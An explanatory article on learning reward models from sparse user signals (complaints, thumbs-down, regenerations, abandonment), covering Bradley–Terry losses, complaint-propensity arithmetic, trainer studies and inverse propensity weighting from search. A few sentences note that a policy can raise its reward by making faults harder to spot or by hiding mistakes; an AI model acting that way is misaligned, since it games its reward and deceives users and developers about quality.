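# Learning reward models from complaints and silence

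## What signals do users leave, and how does a reward model use them?

A reward model predicts how good an AI system's response is. Developers use its score to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses that people read. Most reward models have learned from paid workers who compare answers and pick the better one, but they can also learn from what ordinary users do. After reading an answer, a few users flag it or press a thumbs-down button, and some ask for another version. Most do nothing that shows whether they liked the answer. These signals cost little to collect and cover what people really ask, but they are one-sided. A complaint usually means that something went wrong, but silence may come from a satisfied user or from one who missed an error.

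### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into a training signal in two steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that many later systems built on. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, a model that continues text, and first trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written.

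To provide training data for the reward model, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in the dataset yielded many times that number of comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training pushes it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.

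The rule that connects numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let x stand for a response together with the conversation that led to it, and r(x) for its score. Then

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance of winning. If an annotator preferred x_w (the winner) to x_l (the loser), the loss for that pair, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

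loss = −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)).

The loss is 0.13 when the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, 0.69 when their scores are equal, and 2.13 when the winner scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

In the second step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise

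average r(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. The penalty restricts how far the policy can follow a mistaken score, but it does not correct the score.

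Practice has changed since 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of such training, with automatic correctness checks replacing the learned reward in areas such as mathematics. Models now also produce many of the preference labels, but frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

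### Why a lone thumbs-down supplies no pair

The Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference between two scores, r(x_w) for the preferred response and r(x_l) for the rejected one. A thumbs-down gives the developer a response that the user judged poor, which can serve as x_l, but no preferred response to serve as x_w.

A well-liked response to a different prompt cannot supply the missing comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Comparisons can therefore fix the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but not their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues handled this by shifting their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A thumbs-down, however, is a judgement about the absolute level, because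 it means the response fell below what this user would accept.

Regeneration comes closer to giving a preference pair, because the log then holds two responses to the same prompt. But the user requested the second response before seeing it and may like it less than the first. Developers can also use losses that accept unpaired labels, so a disliked response doesn't need a preferred one to compare it with.

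### What users leave behind

The main signals differ in how much they record, and every one of them has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the log holds | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The response, often with a category or a comment | The user objects to a refusal that was correct |
| Thumbs-down | The response and a single mark against it | The user hit the wrong button |
| Regeneration | The old response and the new one | The user was curious about another version |
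| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user's next message, and a classifier's reading of it | The message contains a pasted error log that only sounds angry |
| Edit or undo | The text before and after the change | The user had a new idea about what to write |
| Abandonment | The time of the last message, and nothing after it | The user had what they needed and left |

Some of these explanations are common enough in real data that researchers have had to work around them. *WildReward* (2026), which drew about 186,000 training examples from real conversations, warns that users often react badly to a refusal even when the model was right to refuse. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed how developers at Google talked to a coding assistant. Their sentiment classifier frequently mistook pasted error messages for frustration, so they had to extract the human-written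 words and classify those again.

Abandonment is the hardest of the six signals to interpret. Users often leave once they are satisfied, which is how *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) explains finding positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. But users also leave because they are dissatisfied. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some users said they stopped giving feedback once an assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and others said they dropped a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Unless a developer counts departures as complaints, satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave are both recorded as silent.

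Users rarely rate responses explicitly. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 uses of the dislike button, or 0.16%. The same sessions contained 199 complaints in words, 187 dismissals, 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones. In another 756 cases, the user skimmed the response, replying within 30 seconds and too soon to have read it properly given its length. Hong and colleagues attribute the rarity of dislikes to the fact that rating a response does almost nothing to help users finish their task. The counts of repeated and rephrased questions deserve more caution than the smaller counts, because Hong and colleagues identified these questions by their similarity to the previous one and had a language model check them, and a user may have a good reason to ask nearly the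 same thing twice.

The pattern was similar at Google, where Nam and colleagues sampled 372 developers, who produced about 36,000 turns in nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of the turns, while a classifier found negative wording in about 7% and positive wording in about 1%. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the classifier on 85% of the turns it had classified as negative.

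How often users "complain" depends heavily on what the developer counts as a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) define negative feedback broadly in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They include turns where a user rephrases the request, points out an error with or without a correction, or asks for something missing, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?". They labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the part from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot service, 85 of the 86 user turns from the fifth onwards contained feedback of some kind, and positive feedback was rare. A request for an axis label can be an ordinary next step in the work, so a definition this broad also counts many requests from satisfied users as negative feedback.

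Finding such follow-ups automatically adds more error. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, for the task. On the fully labelled conversations, it caught 36% of the turns with feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged were correct. A stronger model would presumably do better, but any log of dissatisfied follow-ups still depends partly on what the detector can recognise.

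### How user signals differ from paid annotation

User signals accumulate as a by-product of running a service, whereas paid comparisons take money and annotators' time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts each pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and ten seconds to five minutes; a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. Longer answers take more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent about seven minutes on each comparison, using deliberately difficult queries. A smaller contract with a commercial supplier costs roughly $500,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

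A developer who pays annotators to judge 10,000 pairs can expect close to 10,000 judgements, on pairs the developer chose. Users decide for themselves which responses to judge, so the responses with feedback may differ systematically from those without it. The resulting error is called selection bias.

Users' feedback is more realistic than contractors' because users know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and might misread the writer's intent. But because users write their own prompts, the people who judge one sort of response may differ from those who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model that learns from these ratings may attribute them to the jargon when they were actually due to the audience.

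ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better, which yields a Bradley–Terry pair from a real user with a real question. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies these comparisons and points out that users have no incentive or duty to judge carefully, so it is hard to tell a considered choice from a careless click.

### Notation for complaints and silence

Consider one user who reads one response x. Let D = 1 if the user is dissatisfied and D = 0 otherwise. Let A = 1 if the user is disposed to act on dissatisfaction in some way that the developer records, and A = 0 otherwise. A complaint requires both, so

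C = D × A.

The dissatisfaction rate, d(x), is the probability that a user is dissatisfied with x. The complaint propensity, a(x), is the probability that a dissatisfied user complains. The complaint rate is their product, d(x)a(x). Since a(x) refers only to dissatisfied users, this holds even if the users who are hardest to please are also the quickest to complain.

| D | A | What happened | What the log holds |
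|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Dissatisfied, and complained | Complaint |
| 1 | 0 | Dissatisfied, and let it pass | Silence |
| 0 | 1 | Satisfied, but would have complained about a bad response | Silence |
| 0 | 0 | Satisfied, and would have let a bad response pass | Silence |

The last three rows look identical to the developer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for signs of approval, using the example of a user who copies a response. A copy shows that the user was satisfied, but users who don't copy could belong to any of three groups. The example also shows why the propensity needs to depend on x. People copy good answers to factual questions because they want to keep them, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they liked it.

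So far only dissatisfied users complain. To allow for misclicks and the other innocent reasons, let f(x) be the false complaint rate, the probability that a satisfied user of x is recorded as complaining. The complaint rate becomes

d(x)a(x) + (1 − d(x))f(x) = f(x) + d(x)(a(x) − f(x)).

Even a small f matters when a is small. With d = 0.3, a = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the complaint rate is 2.2%, and nearly a third of the complaints come from satisfied users. The right-hand side also shows that dissatisfaction affects the complaint rate only through the gap between a and f. If f is larger than a, more dissatisfaction means fewer complaints. This could easily happen if a developer counts abandonment as a complaint, and satisfied users leave promptly while dissatisfied ones stay to argue. When an automatic detector misses complaints, it lowers a, and when it mistakes neutral messages for complaints,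 it raises f.

### The naive method

The simplest way to train on such a log is to label every complaint "bad" and every silent case "good", then fit a classifier to the labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a very similar method that Meta used in production to improve its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For most of the user signals it tried, including the thumbs-down, Meta trained a classifier on labels of 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not. It used these classifiers only in a supporting role, because the user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The main reward came from a Bradley–Terry model trained on annotators' comparisons.

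Such a classifier is a sound way to predict who will press the button, but a developer who treats a low prediction as a sign of quality will be misled. If we ignore false complaints, the classifier's output approaches d(x)a(x) as data accumulate, whereas the developer wanted d(x).

Suppose that d = 0.3 and a = 0.05 for every response, and that the log covers 100,000 responses. Users were dissatisfied with 30,000 of them but complained about only 1,500, or 1.5% of the total. All 1,500 "bad" labels are right, but 28,500 of the 98,500 "good" labels, or 29%, are wrong. With ten times as much data, 29% of the "good" labels would still be wrong.

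If a were the same for every response, the classifier would understate dissatisfaction twentyfold but still rank responses correctly, and the ranking is most of what the policy needs. When a varies, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a second response with d = 0.1 might have a = 0.2 because its faults are easier to spot. Its complaint rate would be 2%, so the naive method would rank it below the first response, even though the first left three times as many users dissatisfied. Because the complaint rate is the product of a and d, halving a lowers it as much as halving d, so a policy trained on this reward gains equally from either.

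## What does it mean when a user does not complain?

A developer who labels every silent case "good" assumes that silent users are satisfied. The size of the resulting error depends only on the dissatisfaction rate d and the complaint propensity a, which is how often dissatisfied users complain.

### The probability of dissatisfaction given silence

Leave false complaints aside at first. A dissatisfied user stays silent with probability 1 − a, so the dissatisfied and silent make up d(1 − a) of all users. Everyone who does not complain makes up 1 − da. Dividing one by the other gives

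P(dissatisfied | silence) = d(1 − a) / (1 − da).

With d = 0.3 and a = 0.05, this comes to 0.285 / 0.985, or 0.289. The user's silence lowers the chance that they are dissatisfied from 30% to 28.9%. If a were 0.9, the result would be 0.03 / 0.73, or 0.041, and silence would be strong evidence of satisfaction.

| Complaint propensity a | Dissatisfied given silence, if d = 0.3 | Dissatisfied given silence, if d = 0.1 |
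|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.289 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.255 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

A developer rarely knows a or d but does know the complaint rate, c = da, which is enough to limit how far silence can lower the estimate. In terms of c, the formula becomes (d − c) / (1 − c), which is lower than d by c(1 − d) / (1 − c). Since c cannot exceed d, silence lowers the estimate by at most c.

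On real services, a user's silence is very weak evidence that a response was good. The Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied in 2025 rated only 0.6% of turns, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the absence of a thumbs-down could lower the estimated chance that a response was bad by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the sessions that Hong and colleagues searched, there were about 1.1 dislikes, written complaints and dismissals in total per 100 sessions. These figures are averages, and silence from a user who often complains would be much stronger evidence.

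False complaints change the calculation slightly. It is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability of dissatisfaction divided by the probability of satisfaction. Silence multiplies the odds by

(1 − a) / (1 − f).

If dissatisfied users complain at the same rate as satisfied ones (a = f), silence carries no information about satisfaction. If f is larger, as it may be when a developer counts leaving as a complaint, silence is evidence of dissatisfaction. Suppose that 60% of satisfied users leave after an answer but only 40% of dissatisfied ones do. The users who stay are counted as silent, and their odds of being dissatisfied are half again as high as those of users overall. If 30% of all users are dissatisfied, about 39% of the silent ones are.

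### Trainers who teach by withholding a response

Researchers who let people train robots and virtual agents had to interpret silence long before chat assistants existed. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning from evaluative feedback as a setting in which a person watches an agent act and gives instant feedback on its decisions. Some early systems scored a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, and either ignored actions that drew no response or scored them as zero.

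Dog trainers show why both choices lose information. Many give a treat for the right behaviour and do nothing otherwise, so no treat means the dog got it wrong. With a trainer who only scolds, no scolding means the dog got it right.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), built this idea into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. It models a trainer who has a correct action in mind for every situation. After each action the trainer judges whether it was correct, and misjudges with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct gives a reward with probability 1 − μ⁺ and otherwise stays silent. A trainer who thinks it was wrong gives a punishment with probability 1 − μ⁻ and otherwise stays silent. Apart from the misjudgements, 1 − μ⁻ is the complaint propensity a. The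 probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action, and
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each action is the correct one. All actions start out equally likely. After every response, or lack of one, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that outcome if the action were correct, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

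Suppose an agent has four equally likely actions, ε = 0.05, and the trainer does nothing after the agent tries one. If the trainer mostly rewards (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), SABL multiplies the tried action's probability by 0.14 and each of the others by 0.86. After normalization, the tried action's probability falls from 25% to about 5%. If the trainer mostly punishes (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), it rises to 67%. If the two μ values are equal, it stays at 25%.

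SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. I-SABL, the "inferring" version, estimates them during training. Once rewards and punishments have settled the correct action in a few situations, the record shows how often this trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions. I-SABL starts with a guess at the whole behaviour and works out how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the record if the guess were true. It then picks, for each situation, the action with the highest value of

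α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences),

where the counts refer to that action in that situation. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β averages, over all the combinations of habits, the logarithm of how much likelier silence is after a correct action than after a wrong one. It is positive for a trainer who seems to go quiet when things go well, and negative for one who goes quiet when they go badly. I-SABL uses the new behaviour as its next guess and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

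### What happened when people trained these agents

Participants in the user studies trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when the training was over. Some were university students, and others came from internet forums about dog training.

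In a comparison that 71 people completed, the dog learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with an algorithm that skipped silent episodes, and 19% with one that scored them as zero. SABL ran with equal μ values and so ignored silence too. Its advantage therefore came from how it handled explicit feedback, and the comparison does not show that interpreting silence helps.

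The comparison of I-SABL with SABL tests more directly whether silence is informative, though only 26 people finished at least one session. The dog learned all 12 positions in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL, a statistically significant difference. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the positions right, which is consistent with I-SABL needing some explicit feedback before it can infer anything from silence. Dog trainers were also much more common in this group. They tend to reward and seldom punish, which makes their silence especially informative.

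*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) also reports experiments with simulated trainers in a grid world, where the agent had to work out which of 192 behaviours the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, correct habits assumed | SABL, equal μ values assumed | SABL, opposite habits assumed |
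|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 65 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time the agent needed to learn, and interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually stopped it from learning. With the trainer who mostly punishes, the closest match to a log of complaints, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses on average. As the agent improved, the trainer had less to punish, and I-SABL treated the growing silence as approval. But this simulated trainer punished about 86% of wrong actions, whereas an a of 0.05 means that users complain about one bad response in 20.

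Human trainers also behave differently from chat users. Loftin and colleagues called a trainer inactive if they responded to fewer than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones. Trainers were inactive in only 3 of the 227 sessions with volunteers. They mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, responded to both kinds of action in 93, and mostly punished in 6. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk responded to both kinds in 446 of 519 sessions. By this definition, nearly every user of a deployed assistant is inactive. The volunteers and workers had set out to teach something, while a chat user usually just wants an answer.

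I-SABL can also learn a trainer's habits, because the same person responds to the same 12 situations repeatedly. Most chat users complain rarely, and about prompts that seldom recur. The approach would be easier to apply to a minority of frequent users who rate answers often.

In the larger volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards. Whether the agent looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. In 6.9% of the study's sessions, the trainer began by mostly rewarding and later punished mistakes as well. One participant reported letting mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task. When a trainer changes habits in this way, silence early on suggests that the agent made a mistake, but later it may well mean that the agent acted correctly.

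### Telling people what silence means

A developer could also try to settle what silence means by telling users. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested this with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30% of the time.

The learning program played 1,000 games, choosing moves partly from its own experience and partly from the volunteers' judgements. It estimated the probability that a move was good as

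C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and C is the assumed accuracy of the teacher, here 0.7. One approval gives 0.7, one disapproval 0.3, and no judgement 0.5. If the program treats silence as approval, an unjudged move therefore goes from 0.5 to 0.7.

Each volunteer first judged two videos with no guidance about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they would not recognise the moves.

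| Source of the judgements | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| No guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |
| Told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |

Telling volunteers that silence meant approval made their judgements less useful, and telling them it meant disapproval made almost no difference. Cederborg and colleagues also kept the judgements fixed and changed only how the program interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval worked best, even for volunteers who had been told it meant disapproval.

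Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally mean approval when they say nothing, but they also give a more mundane explanation. The experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, so most of the moves were better than random. The program did better with a "good" label for every move than with a "bad" label for every move, regardless of what the volunteers had said.

When d = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the formula for silence implies that about 90% of silent users are satisfied, but so are 90% of all users. If treating silence as approval improves a reward model, the developer should check whether labelling every response "good" would have improved it as much.

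### Feedback depends on what the learner did before

SABL assumes that a trainer's response depends only on whether the action was right. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that it also depends on how the learner behaved earlier. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the third and last run, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The dogs differed only in the first two runs, where they behaved worse than, the same as or better than in the third.

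The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first step of the last run, the average rating was +9.8 when the dog had behaved worse before, −18.3 when it had behaved the same, and −10.8 when it had behaved better. So workers praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour. As the learner adopts a good action, that action becomes its average behaviour, so the advantage shrinks to zero. This would explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, although MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainers may have got tired.

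The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, so the agent keeps what it has learned. If a program instead averages in a zero for every silence, its estimate for a well-learned action drifts back towards zero, and the agent may choose a different action.

Participants used the slider to rate every step, so the experiment shows how people's standards change but provides little evidence about when they stay silent. If chat users judge in the same way, d(x) depends on both x and what the user has come to expect. People could complain about an answer that pleased them last year after they have used a better model, and a developer who pools complaints from several model versions would be mixing different standards.

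The stage of the conversation matters too. Liu and colleagues found feedback in almost all later turns. Many satisfied users have presumably left by then, so a disproportionate share of the complaints a reward model learns from comes from long conversations.

### Good abandonment in web search

Search engine users are silent when they look at the results page and leave without clicking on anything. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who measured search quality initially took this as a sign of dissatisfaction. But results pages increasingly included the answers themselves. Someone who searches for the weather and sees the forecast at the top has no reason to click.

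In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) gave the name "good abandonment" to searches where the results page meets the user's need without a click or further query. They sampled Google queries that the user had not followed with a click or another query within 24 hours, then judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have answered each one.

| Country | Mobile queries that a page could have answered | PC queries that a page could have answered |
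|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, since they include unclear cases and ignore what the page showed. For the pages people saw, *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites the same study's finding that 36% of abandoned mobile queries in the United States were likely good, compared with 14.3% on PCs.

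All these percentages rest on guesses about what users wanted, and Li and colleagues give an example of how such a guess can be wrong. While watching a basketball game, one of them searched for the name of a team, IUPUI, only to find out what the letters stood for. The results page showed the answer. But the query looked like an attempt to reach the university's website, so they would have counted leaving without a click as a failure.

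Williams and colleagues gave 60 people short tasks that a search results page could answer, such as converting a measurement, and asked whether they were satisfied. The participants clicked on nothing after 576 of their 607 queries, yet said they were satisfied with 194 of the 274 tasks, or 71%. Satisfaction appeared lower in ordinary use. The researchers also took abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs for June 2015, and outside judges thought the user was satisfied in 45% of the 3,489 usable cases. The first two judges to see a query agreed only 73% of the time.

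Williams and colleagues looked at what people did on the page to tell good abandonment from bad. Their classifier was right 75% of the time. More swiping was associated with slightly lower satisfaction, but total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. This is a reason for chat developers to be cautious about inferring satisfaction from the time a user spends on an answer.

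A chat assistant tries to answer everything on the spot, so a satisfied user often has nothing left to do, like someone who has looked up a weather forecast. The kind of request gives some indication of whether a user left satisfied. In the search data, short factual questions and requests for local addresses were among the most common types of query that a results page could answer, while a query about how to do well in a job interview needed more than the page could hold. By analogy, a reward model that treats all departures from a chat alike will misjudge some of them. A user who asks for a currency conversion and leaves probably got what they came for, but one who leaves after a third failed attempt to fix a program probably didn't.

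### Four kinds of silence

The formula divides silent users into satisfied and dissatisfied, but the reasons for silence are more varied.

| Silence | The user's situation | Value of D |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The response did what the user wanted | 0 |
| Indifferent | The result matters too little for the user to react | 0 or 1, depending on where the developer draws the line |
| Resigned | The user saw a fault but expects nothing from reporting it | 1 |
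| Unaware | The response contains an error that the user did not notice | 0 |

Users who don't complain may often be indifferent. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) describes a study that asked people why they had abandoned a web search, in some cases at the moment they did it. One in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Such departures are weak evidence of whether a response was good or bad.

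Resignation is more troublesome because it can make a worsening service look better. Some users in the *Feedback by Design* interviews stopped giving feedback after repeated basic mistakes, so *a* can fall as *d* rises. If *d* rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and *a* falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the complaint rate falls from 1.5% to 1.2%.

Resigned users may also stop asking. Li and colleagues found that searches for local businesses made up 26% of the answerable abandoned queries on Chinese PCs but under 3% on Chinese mobile phones. The results for these searches were often poor, and Li and colleagues suspect that mobile users had stopped making them because every search took more effort on a phone. If so, the mobile logs contain few examples of the worst results.

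Users who don't notice an error raise a different problem, because the definition of D counts them as satisfied. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 responses contain a serious error, that users notice 100 of these errors, and that they complain about 5. A developer who somehow knew that a was 0.05 could infer the 100 dissatisfied users from the 5 complaints. But the calculation would miss the other 50 errors, and a model that hides its mistakes would increase the number of unnoticed errors. The developer needs someone other than the user to check the answers to find them.

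## How does weighting correct for unequal chances of complaint?

Complaint rates mislead because some dissatisfied users are much more likely to complain than others. Clicks on search results mislead in a similar way. People click mostly near the top of the page, partly because they rarely look at the rest, so a result without a click may be irrelevant or unseen. Search researchers correct for this by giving more weight to clicks in places where few people look. Developers can likewise give more weight to complaints from users who are less likely to complain when dissatisfied, but it is harder to find out who would complain than where people look.

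### Clicks and the examination hypothesis

The correction starts from the examination hypothesis, which states that a user clicks on a result if they have examined it and find it relevant, and not otherwise. If examination depends only on the rank k at which the result appears, then

P(click) = p_k × P(relevant),

where p_k, the propensity, is the probability that a user examines the result at rank k. The complaint rate d(x)a(x) has the same form, with dissatisfaction in place of relevance and the disposition to complain in place of examination.

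Suppose a developer trains a new ranker on raw clicks and labels every unclicked result irrelevant. A relevant result that the old ranker put in tenth place has few clicks, so the new ranker learns to put it low again. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this by counting each click 1/p_k times, where p_k is the probability that a user examines the result in position k. If users examine the tenth result a tenth of the time, a click there counts as ten. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, and statisticians first used it for sample surveys.

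Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. For one query, let r(y) = 1 if result y is relevant and 0 if not. The true loss of a new ranking is

L = Σ r(y) × rank(y),

and the estimate from clicks is

L̂ = Σ rank(y) / p(y), added up over the clicked results only.

Here rank(y) is the result's place in the new ranking, and p(y) is the propensity of the place where the user could have seen it in the old one. To show that the estimate is right on average, let e(y) = 1 if the user examined y. A click means that e(y)r(y) = 1, and the average of e(y) is p(y), so

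average of L̂ = Σ p(y) × r(y) × rank(y) / p(y) = Σ r(y) × rank(y) = L.

The propensities cancel. Unclicked results don't appear in the estimate, so nobody needs to know why a user didn't click them. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to other measures of ranking quality, including ones that give most weight to the top of the page, and showed how to train neural networks with these measures.

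### How well weighting worked in search

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. They took a public Yahoo dataset in which experts had judged the results, trained a weak ranker on 1% of it, and simulated users who saw that ranker's results. The users examined the result at rank k with probability 1/k. They clicked on every relevant result they examined and on 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

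As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained directly on the experts' judgements. The unweighted ranker barely improved with more data, because its main error came from bias in the clicks. But the unweighted ranker did better when there was little data, since large weights also magnify chance differences. Weighting kept its advantage even when the simulated users clicked on 30% of the irrelevant results they examined, which made 60% of all clicks wrong.

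Joachims and colleagues then trained rankers on 21 days of real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles. In a live test, each results page mixed results from two rankers, and a ranker won if users clicked more on its results. The weighted ranker won 87 times, lost 48 and tied 83 against the hand-tuned ranker already in use. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 times, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences were statistically significant, although the weighted ranker had learned from only about 7,200 clicks.

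### Estimating the propensities

To use these weights, a search engine's developers need to know how often people examine each rank. Over seven days, Joachims and colleagues measured this by swapping the top result with the one at a random rank between 1 and 21. The formerly top result was just as relevant in its new place, so any fall in its click rate had to come from fewer people examining it. If people click on such results 30% of the time at rank 1 and 6% at rank 8, then p₈ is a fifth of p₁. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranker has the lowest loss.

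Swaps put worse results at the top for some users, and developers have to repeat them whenever people's habits change. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) avoids swaps by learning the propensities and the ranker together. If a click requires both examination and relevance, known propensities can be used to learn relevance by weighting clicks by 1/propensity, and known relevance can be used to learn the propensities by weighting clicks by 1/relevance. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at both and uses each to improve the other.

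In simulations with the same Yahoo data, this worked about as well as estimating propensities from randomly shuffled results. The scores below are nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1 and gives the highest places the most weight.

| How the ranker was trained | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Weak ranker that produced the original results | 0.675 |
| Clicks without correction | 0.704 |
| Clicks weighted with propensities from shuffled results | 0.725 |
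| Clicks weighted with jointly learned propensities | 0.729 |
| Experts' judgements | 0.740 |

Ai and colleagues also simulated users who began to look further down the page after the shuffling experiment. Weighting with the old propensities then produced a worse ranker than no correction. The jointly learned propensities adapted to the change.

Agarwal and colleagues object that joint learning only works with an accurate model of relevance, and that obtaining one is at least as hard as the original problem. Ai and colleagues partly concede this and expect their algorithm to do badly when even the best available ranker is poor. Their algorithm also assumes that whether a user examines a result depends only on its rank.

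### What takes the place of rank

Each complaint gets weight 1/a(x) and each silence gets zero, so the average is d(x)a(x) / a(x) = d(x). But chat responses have no rank, and most of the things that affect how likely a dissatisfied user is to complain are harder to vary in an experiment than rank is.

| What affects the propensity | Example | Can the developer vary it at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A thumbs-down button may be in plain view or inside a menu | Yes |
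| Task type | Users may report broken code but let a weak joke pass | No, because a different task needs a different response |
| User | Some people rate answers often and others never do | No, but past behaviour gives some indication |
| Visibility of the error | A crash is obvious, while a wrong date is easy to miss | Partly, for example by highlighting claims to check |

A developer could copy the swap experiment by giving a random half of users a more prominent complaint button. If 3% of them complain, compared with 1% of the others, and there are few false complaints, the new button has tripled the propensity. The experiment does not show whether programmers complain more readily than people who ask for poems, because those two groups also receive different responses.

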